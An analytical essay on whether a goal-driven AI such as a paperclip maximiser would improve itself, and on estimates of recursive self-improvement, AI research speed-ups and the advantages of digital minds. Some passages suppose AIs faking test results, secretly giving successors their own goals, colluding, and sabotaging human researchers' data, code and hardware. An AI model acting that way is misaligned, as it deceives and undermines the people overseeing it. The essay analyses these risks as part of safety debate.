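He thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because easier abilities should usually come first. Most people can understand why a powerful AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous (he cites *Terminator 2*), only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He saw the same pattern in GPT-4, which could explain the risks but didn't seem to be very good at AI research. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at about human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". That would give humans a chance to solve alignment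 first.

Salib also argues that the dangerous orders are less worrying than they look. If aligning an AI were easier than improving one, people could probably align AIs soon, since they can already improve them. But this assumes that alignment is about as hard for an AI as for people. People want an AI to respect a complicated and partly unspoken set of values, whereas a paperclip maximiser only has to pass on the goal of making paperclips. That goal is simpler, so the maximiser might solve its alignment problem long before people solved theirs.

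### Would changing its own code avoid the problem?

An AI could modify itself a little at a time instead of building a successor, checking each change and keeping backups. Salib, posting as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, replied that this doesn't remove the risk, because an AI whose goal has changed will want to protect its new goal and so won't choose to restore the backup. He allows that an AI might predict such a change and stop just before it, but he doubts it could do so without first learning to read its own goals.

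A careful AI could have an unmodified copy of itself test the new version and decide whether to give it control of anything. This would catch obvious failures, but it would be less reliable if the new version were clever enough to recognise the test and pretend to want paperclips. People face much the same difficulty when they test AIs.

Some improvements avoid most of the risk. An AI that moves to faster computers keeps its software, and it could use narrow programs as tools without letting them influence its plans. Salib agrees that better hardware is relatively safe but considers it limited. The AI might need to build a semiconductor factory, which people could notice, and he thinks even a large increase in speed might create new priorities. Extra copies also worry him, because large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended. These are reasons for caution, but they don't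 show that a paperclip AI would refuse every improvement. If a change raised output by 10% and had a 1% chance of altering the goal, the AI in the 100-year example would make it.

The imaginary maximiser has another advantage over the trained systems Salib has in mind, because it can inspect its goal, which is a utility function. Omohundro expects an AI to write out its goal as clearly as it can before modifying itself, so that later versions will keep serving that goal. But Everitt and colleagues' proof of goal preservation assumes foresight that a real AI would lack, because it couldn't predict everything a more intelligent successor would do. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Yudkowsky and others on how an agent could justify trusting a successor it can't fully simulate. It also cites a study by Sahoo and colleagues, published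 the same year, in which alignment-related results shifted over a limited series of updates. Nobody yet knows how well a goal would survive a long series of updates.

The online essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is more hopeful. Its goal is AIs that people can trust to build trustworthy successors, but the reasoning applies equally to an AI that wants paperclips. Each generation would only have to align a slightly more capable one, not something vastly cleverer than itself. AIs might also be better than humans at interpreting one another, since they may "think" in the same language.

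Small steps make each check easier, but the risks add up because each generation passes on its goal, including any mistakes in it. If each step has a 1% chance of losing the original goal, that goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps. A maximiser might still accept those odds if the final system were more than about three times as productive as the original, although it would have a strong reason to look for a safer method first.

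### Would rivals or developers force its hand?

If nothing threatens the AI, waiting can be better than either improving at once or never improving. In the 100-year example, with a 40% risk of losing the goal, improving now yields an average of 0.6 × 198 = 118.8 years' worth of clips. Suppose the AI could instead cut the risk to 5% by stopping production for ten years to study alignment. It would then spend a year on the improvement and have 89 years left at double output, for an average of 0.95 × 178 = 169.1, so it should wait, as Salib predicts.

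If there is a 40% chance that a rival AI destroys the AI during those ten years, and improving now would make it safe from attack, the value of waiting falls to about 101.5, so it should improve now. Even an AI that takes the danger seriously might therefore improve itself because it expects others to do so.

Salib thinks AIs could avoid such a race. The first AI able to improve itself would have no others to coordinate with, and if a few more followed, they might agree more easily than dozens of human laboratories spread across the world. They might show one another their code to prove they meant to keep a promise, or predict one another's choices if they were exact copies. He suggests they might even hold back human researchers by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their programs or damaging their hardware.

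The proposal to share code conflicts with his claim that nobody can read an AI's learned goals from its code, and he concedes in a footnote that this could be a hard problem. If AIs could read each other's goals well enough to trust a pact, they would also be much better at checking a successor's goals, and would have less reason to hold back. Exact copies don't face this difficulty, but competing companies' AIs wouldn't be copies of one another.

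Whether a pact lasts also depends on what each AI would prefer to do if it were sure the others would wait. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each does better by going ahead whatever the others do, so the pact needs some way to punish cheats. In a *stag hunt*, each prefers to wait as long as everyone else does, and trust may be enough. Salib suggests that AI development may be more like a stag hunt. The same dispute has arisen about people. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 meeting organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where one framing of the choice was a prisoner's dilemma between companies or countries. Some of those present rejected the comparison.

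A later online post, *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, makes a similar argument, addressed partly to future AI systems. In the comments, one participant describes a role-playing exercise in which people played AIs whose goals conflicted with their makers'. The players refused to set off an intelligence explosion because they didn't think they could control the result. The argument can therefore persuade people playing AIs, but this is weak evidence about what real AIs would do. The participant adds that AIs would face the same pressures to race as humans, since each might expect another company's AI to go ahead anyway. Another commenter suggests that an AI with a few months' lead could limit itself to careful self-improvement and still win.

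Salib's argument is about improvements that an AI chooses to make. At present, developers decide what to build. According to the post, their models are helping to build replacements rather than really improving themselves, and the company will discard each model once it has a better one. If a model refused to help, the company could retrain it or try another. Salib admits that humans might push AI past human level without any AI's agreement.

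Conitzer reports that AI companies are starting to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs an even better one. Humans are still needed for some steps, but AIs already do others. With a single prompt, he got a publicly available AI to train a language model from scratch. When he asked it to improve the model, it tried a range of improvements. It showed no reluctance, but this doesn't test Salib's prediction, because the model it trained was far weaker than itself and no threat to it.

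The prospect of replacement also changes the calculation for a paperclip maximiser. Suppose its developers will replace it in a year with a machine that makes no paperclips. If it does nothing about this, it makes one year's worth of paperclips. If it can spend that year designing the replacement, with a 10% chance of passing on its goal, the average is 0.1 × 198 = 19.8 years' worth. That is far better than one year's worth, though far worse than what it could expect if it had another 100 years to run. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question about a similar choice, in which an AI designing its successor can give the successor the goals in the official specification, or secretly give it the AI's own goals while making it look compliant.

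Developers could make an AI more capable even if no AI ever aimed to improve itself. If its goal were still to make as many paperclips as possible, it would be no less dangerous than if it had improved itself.

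## How far and how fast could self-improvement go?

A paperclip AI that could double its ability only once would be much less dangerous than one whose every improvement made the next come sooner. The mathematician Irving John Good made the original case for expecting the more dangerous kind. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better machines. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He was hopeful about this, and his article opens with the claim that the survival of man "depends on the early construction" of such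 a machine.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. By definition, the machine could design a better machine than people could, but the new machine might be only slightly better than the first. If each improvement were a tenth the size of the one before, an endless series of them would total only 1.11 times the first improvement. Or the improvements might stay the same size while each took twice as long to find as the last. Yudkowsky therefore treats Good's argument as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its extra intelligence to improve itself.

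### A simple model of the returns

In the simplest model that researchers now use, how far and how fast self-improvement could go depends on one number, *r*. It is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software quality can mean how much useful AI work a given set of chips can do. For example, if a better algorithm halves the computing that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

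If *S* is software quality and *E* is cumulative effort, then *S* is proportional to *E*^*r*. To double *S*, researchers have to multiply *E* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the previous one. But if AI does all the research, each doubling of quality also makes the research go twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last.

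If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before, but the AI works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work and therefore twice as long. If *r* is 1, the extra work and extra speed cancel out, so every doubling takes the same time. The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took a year.

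| *r* | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 4.8 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

With *r* at 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about three years and five months. That can't happen, so the model must break down somewhere. There is a limit to what a given set of chips can do, however good the software is, and *r* has to fall as software approaches that limit.

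Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, build a fuller model in which the outcome depends on *r*, on how far efficiency is from its limits, and on how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over. A large initial speed-up could make progress fast even if *r* is below 1. If full automation immediately made research eight times as fast, every time in the table would shrink to an eighth. Ten doublings would then take only about three years with *r* at 0.8, even though progress would be slowing throughout.

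### Is *r* above 1?

Eth and Davidson (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, think *r* may well be above 1. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, they argue that past research has improved algorithms fast enough for the feedback loop to overcome diminishing returns, even with no additional chips. Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, put it at about 1.4 for image-recognition software and about 0.8 for a chess program. Davidson and Houlden estimate 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software as a whole, with a middle value of 1.2. Each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last if *r* were 0.4, but only 0.6 times as long if it were 3.6, so the estimates leave open whether progress would slow down or speed up.

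The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that Good's prediction about growth is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, which its defenders haven't supplied. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip for decades, but economists found that each doubling eventually took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

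This trend is real, but it is compatible with an *r* well above 1. At one doubling every two years, chips went through about 20 doublings in the four decades those economists studied. An 18-fold increase in researchers is only a little over four doublings of effort, so *r* was close to 5 even though ideas got much harder to find. Chip makers were also building increasingly expensive factories, so research wasn't the only cause of this progress. The growing difficulty of finding ideas would prevent an explosion only if it outpaced the speedup in research from better AI.

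Thorstad also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in the ratings of chess programs. But on chess's Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. Linear gains in rating therefore mean exponential gains in the odds against an opponent who isn't improving, which is the position humans would be in during a conflict with a paperclip maximiser.

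His remaining points, about bottlenecks and physical limits, are harder to answer. Any real intelligence explosion would eventually end, but a limit would protect people only if the AI reached it before the AI could outmatch them.

### Would it run short of computing power?

The estimates of *r* come from years when AI developers were adding both researchers and chips. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so some of the progress credited to their effort may be due to the extra chips. In a software intelligence explosion, research effort would grow very quickly while the number of chips stayed roughly the same, and nobody has observed progress under those conditions.

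Suppose half the time in a research project goes on thinking and writing code, and the other half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time at all, research would go only twice as fast. In general, the speed-up is

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*),

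where *f* is the share of the time that AI can shorten, and *s* is how many times faster it does that part.

Eth and Davidson acknowledge that training an AI system from scratch takes months and that improving algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of computing, but they think there are ways round both obstacles. In the LessWrong summary of *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, they add that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If software that is twice as efficient also halves the waiting time in the example, the project takes 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3 of the original time, and research goes 3.3 times as fast. Waiting would not set a fixed limit on the speed of research as long as these efficiency gains continued.

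This answer works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. If ideas have to be tested on models nearly as large as the largest current one, and the largest models keep growing, developers will use the savings for bigger runs and wait as long as before for results.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to test whether a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Their baseline analysis suggested that it could, because research labour and computing power were substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of the most advanced models, the two became complements, so extra researchers would soon achieve little without more chips. The result therefore depends on what counts as an experiment. A paperclip AI could also try to get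 more chips, but building factories takes much longer than rewriting code.

### What AI was contributing by late 2026

AI already does a large part of the work at the companies that develop it, but most of the figures come from the companies themselves. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its Claude models wrote 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Anthropic also said that between April and June its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

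Research output does not necessarily grow as fast as the amount of code, so Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated how much more research the eightfold increase in code represented. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that code is still as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about code is open to question, because if a model writes three lines where a person would have written one, the line count triples but no more work gets done.

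Asking staff has not worked much better. In a February risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of people who used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report's argument about automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The problems included the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

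Anthropic's own estimates then rose over a few months. In its August risk report, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvement. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document that accompanies a new model), Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), gives that card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

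The best evidence so far is a report that METR published on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews with key staff. Its main measure, an index combining scores on many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years' progress at the earlier rate in one year. Overall, METR judged that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

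METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic's pace would have been about 1.2 without AI.

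The interviews and polls produced much larger numbers. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls on Slack, a messaging system, that the model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If someone writes code 12 times as fast but coding is only half the job, the formula above gives an overall speed-up of 1.8 times.

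METR also listed reasons why its estimate might be wrong. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. The acceleration shows up clearly only with unreleased models, which outsiders can't examine. As thezvi notes, someone who looks only at Anthropic's released models can still argue that the rate of progress hasn't changed, apart from one jump.

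Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it an interest in appearing to advance quickly.

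Salvaggio describes the report as "commissioned by Anthropic", but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* says that Anthropic invited METR and that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so it did not simply repeat the company's account. The figure of 1.9 is therefore more credible than a company's claim about itself, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

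Humans direct all of this improvement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control and use the models mainly as research assistants. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. The question is fair, because the models are helping to build their own replacements. The speed-up is evidence that AI can help to produce better AI, which the paperclip argument depends on, but it isn't evidence about whether an AI would try to do so for reasons of its own.

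### Is this the start of an explosion?

AI could double the pace of research without making it keep accelerating. If AI doubled the pace once and never became more helpful, Anthropic would make two years' progress every year, and the pace would stay the same.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the distinction with a "recursive reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It measures how strongly better AI feeds back into further research, relative to how quickly further progress becomes harder. The effects of small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and die away if it is below 1. AI development could cross this threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration, and it could also be very fast without crossing it.

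Something like the second case may have happened already. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently caused by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while whether people or machines invented it. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

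*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of each feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. Suppose a 10% better AI raises research output by 4%, and 10% more research output makes the next AI 8% better. The elasticities are 0.4 and 0.8, and their product is 0.32. An initial improvement of 10% then feeds back as a further 3.2%, then about 1%, and so on, until the total levels off at 14.7%. If the product were above 1, every round would be bigger than the last.

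Their rough calculation suggests that the real loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also warn that AI might improve at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving as much at broader, economically valuable tasks. That gap would matter to a paperclip maximiser, which would have to run mines and negotiate with suppliers as well as write code.

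The futurist Ramez Naam goes further in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and he sees no upward trend in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. Naam and Cunningham's team both wrote in September, before METR reported its results from Anthropic's unreleased models. Those results make it harder to argue that AI assistance has little effect on the pace of research, but they don't show that the loop can sustain itself, because a strong but fading loop would also produce a single doubling. METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

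Much depends on how soon AI can do AI research without people. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates the company's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. His projection rests on only six months of data, and the last tasks to automate may well be the hardest.

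OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September, it said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it already had a system that could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days, with people directing it. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, introduced the company's first released model that OpenAI itself has rated "High" for AI self-improvement. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI described "High" as roughly equivalent to giving every one of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

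*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, was written by forecasters who pushed their predictions back during 2025. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), they now all expect AI to beat top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028, and think a superhuman AI researcher will most likely arrive in 2027. But they changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, so the new forecasts add little independent evidence that the acceleration will continue.

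## What advantages does a mind on silicon have over a human brain?

An AI that planned no better than a capable person could still get far more done, because it would be software. It could move to faster hardware, run many copies of itself and work through the night. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys these advantages. Bostrom lists ten in *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

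### Is a chip ten million times faster than a brain?

A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second. An ordinary processor's clock ticks about 2 billion times a second, ten million times as fast. Bostrom infers that anything a brain does in under a second can't take much more than a hundred steps in a row, and may take only a few dozen.

That doesn't make a processor ten million times as fast at thinking, because the brain does a huge number of things at each step. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2020) compares the two in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition. One estimate he cites assumes about 10¹¹ neurons, each with 10⁴ connections and firing once a second, which gives 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer can reproduce each signal with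 about one operation, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would match the brain. Carlsmith thinks this is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

The V100, an AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁴ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A mind that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to think at human speed would run at a tenth of that speed on one V100, even though the chip's clock ticks millions of times faster than a neuron fires.

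A mind that runs at a tenth of human speed on one chip would reach human speed on ten if they could share the work evenly. But any steps that have to happen in order limit the gain from adding chips, just as waiting for experiments limits the speed of AI research. If such steps make up 1% of a task, even an unlimited number of chips would finish it only 100 times as fast as one chip. Sotala points out that the extra chips could still be useful, because a mind with more of them might follow more lines of thought at once or consider more before deciding.

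Today's language models produce text faster than people do, but nowhere near ten million times faster. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude spent 11 days in May translating Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. By the Bun team's count, they wrote 690 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That is about 11 tokens a second for each copy, which in ordinary English would be about eight words a second, roughly three times as fast as people talk. The copies spent some time waiting for tests to finish, so their top speed was higher.

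A mind that thinks just 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year, as Sotala notes. Much larger differences may be possible one day. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, if not millions. But we can't infer from a physical limit how fast the first AI to match people would be.

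### Size and memory

Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while processors can exchange signals by light, at 300 million metres a second. Signal speed limits how big a brain can be and still work as one unit. If any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a brain can be only about 60 centimetres across. By Bostrom's calculation, an electronic system under the same limit could be the size of a dwarf planet. Being bigger doesn't guarantee being cleverer, though, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times as big as ours.

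People can hold only four or five things in mind at once. Bostrom warns against comparing this directly with a computer's memory, but he thinks a machine with a larger working memory might immediately grasp some relationships that people have to work out laboriously.

Long-term memory is just as hard to compare. By one estimate Carlsmith cites, an adult remembers about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, far less than a cheap phone holds. But he also reports that a researcher who simulated a brain would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strength of every connection. That figure covers the physical detail a simulation has to track, rather than what an adult remembers.

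### How many copies could a large cluster run?

Most people need two or three decades before they can do productive work, and by the figures Sotala cites, American families spent an average of $216,000 to $252,000 raising a child to 18. Software can be copied as quickly as a file, and every copy starts with everything the original has learned. The number of copies that can run is limited by the available hardware.

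It is very uncertain how much hardware each copy would need. Carlsmith finds it plausible that matching a brain takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and he gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He stresses that scientists understand little about how brains process information. They had mapped the connections between a nematode worm's 302 neurons by 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

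At Carlsmith's price of about $10,000 each, the chips for a cluster of 100,000 V100s would cost $1 billion and could in theory perform 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Chips often have to wait for data, so this estimate assumes that 30% of that capacity goes on useful work, which leaves 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to share out. It also assumes that somebody has written software that thinks as well as a person and fits in the available memory.

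| FLOP/s needed for one human-level mind | Copies running at human speed |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 3,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 30 |
| 10²¹ | None (one copy would run at 0.3% of human speed) |

The V100 is an old chip, so $1 billion would pay for more copies of the AI today. The owner could also run fewer copies at higher speed, as far as each copy's work can be divided among more chips.

A company that has trained a powerful model probably has the hardware to run many copies of it, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith mentions an image-recognition program that took a billion times as much computing to train as it needs to classify one picture. If the training took 100 days, the same machines could then classify ten million pictures a day. Sotala describes a related risk, *hardware overhang*. If hardware improves faster than software, the first program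 that can think like a person may have far more computing available than it needs, and could immediately copy itself or run faster.

Copies also serve as backups. If each stored copy has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, and three are kept in different places, the chance of losing all three in the same year is about one in a million. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models could copy themselves onto other computers without permission.

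### Do copies learn and cooperate better than people?

People share knowledge slowly, by talking, writing and practising. Copies of a neural network could each learn something different and then combine the changes to their internal settings, so that every copy gains what the others learned. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, has often named this as a major advantage of digital minds. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that pool their memories every hour. If none of their experience overlapped, each copy would gain more than 100,000 years of experience every hour.

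Current models do something like this during training, but their settings normally stay the same in everyday use. The copies of Claude that translated Bun used written guides to share what they had worked out, as human colleagues might. Bostrom also notes that minds can swap memories directly only if they store them in the same format.

In principle, software is easier to edit than a brain. Sotala describes a mind that tests changes on thousands of copies of itself over a long period and deletes the failures. Better software has brought large gains in the past. Sotala reports that computers' performance on one production-planning problem improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from better hardware and 43,000 from better algorithms.

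But he admits that many of these advantages depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. People can see every part of a system without understanding how it works. In a study that Carlsmith describes, researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. They found interesting patterns but couldn't work out from them how the chip organises its processing.

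Sotala also thinks a digital mind could avoid some common human errors. When asked how much a company will grow in five years, people tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has grown so far. A mind that could edit its own habits might remove this error, although an AI trained on human writing might learn it from us.

Copies may also find it easier to cooperate. The economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups of selfish people often fail to get something they all want. Suppose 1,000 people can each pay $10 into a project, and every payment produces $100 of benefit, shared equally. If everyone pays, each person gets $100 for $10. But each person's own payment brings them only 10 cents, so a selfish person doesn't pay. A thousand copies of a paperclip maximiser would avoid this problem, because each values every clip equally and would pay whenever that led to more clips overall.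 Bostrom calls such a group a "copy clan".

Even copies with the same goal can get in one another's way. About two minutes into the first full run of the Bun project, copies of Claude began hiding, restoring and discarding unfinished changes to the same files, and Sumner had to ban the commands they were using. He also found that a copy that had written some code tended to favour accepting it, so he had other copies review the code. He showed them only the changes and told them to assume the changes were wrong. Identical copies may pursue different goals if each takes its aims from the job it is given.

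Companies and governments already combine many minds, and Sotala cites Bach's argument that they are intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. On this view, AI would make organisations stronger without changing anything fundamental. Sotala replies that an organisation can add people but can't make any of them think faster. Organisations also tend to become less efficient as they grow, and small groups inside them can divert them from their original goals.

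### What copies were doing in 2026

Most of the speed of the Bun translation came from running many copies at once. The original program had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner thinks three engineers who knew it well would have needed about a year to translate it, or about 6,000 working hours in total. If 64 copies ran day and night for 11 days, they worked about 17,000 hours, so each did about a third as much per hour as an engineer would have. The job still finished more than 30 times sooner. Fewer copies were running at some points, so the one-third figure may understate each copy's hourly output.

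The task also suited the copies unusually well, because they had a working program to imitate and tests with more than a million checks to show whether the translation behaved in the same way. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems and having the instructions changed. Bun lists 19 known cases where the new version broke something that used to work, all since fixed. The copies cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he had an interest in the comparison when he estimated a year's work.

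Anthropic uses agents, AI models that carry out tasks with software tools, on a much larger scale in its own research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. They worked as many hours as 126,000 people working 40-hour weeks. But hours don't measure output, and people still supervised the work.

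Adding agents is much easier than adding people to check them. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and that about 50 of these reach a person. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

### How long a task can an AI complete?

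METR tracks AI progress by a model's 50% *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. METR hired programmers and timed them, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One task, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, takes a person about eight hours. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds, while GPT-5, from 2025, had one of about three hours. By 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as close to the most METR could measure without new tasks. The model may finish a 16-hour task much sooner than a person would.

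A 50% success rate is also low for a plan with many steps. If a plan depends on ten such tasks, and success at one doesn't affect the others, the whole plan succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. An AI that can tell when it has failed can try again, so its chances are much better when results are easy to check.

METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models were weaker where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical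 arguments. Developers can use automatic checks to train models on coding and mathematics, but such checks are hard to devise for tasks like choosing a new research direction.

AI time horizons are harder to compare than they look. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all almost equally hard for AI. It is therefore much easier for a model to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

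In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the measurements exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show that models can complete only much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts suggest. He adds that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. This fits METR's finding about judgement, because real jobs often come with vague instructions and no automatic check on the result.

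### What people have that a data centre lacks

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. In the cluster above, a copy that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use about 33 chips. If each chip draws 300 watts, the copy uses about 10 kilowatts before cooling, as much as 500 brains. Even if 10¹³ FLOP/s were enough, the copy would use about 100 watts. Newer chips do more computing per watt, which would narrow the gap.

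Brains also come with bodies, which can heal minor injuries and do physical work such as growing food, mending a roof or replacing a broken pump. People depend on one another and on farms and hospitals, but our species lived without electricity for nearly all of its history. A data centre needs a constant supply of electricity, and it can't replace its own failed chips. If 5% of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60% would still work after ten years and less than 8% after fifty.

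The electricity would probably fail long before that. Power stations, power lines and cooling systems need fuel, spare parts and people to operate them. Making new chips takes skilled workers, very pure chemicals and precise machines from many suppliers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic says shortages of energy and chips could slow AI progress, though the company considers a slowdown unlikely because it has seen no sign of one so far.

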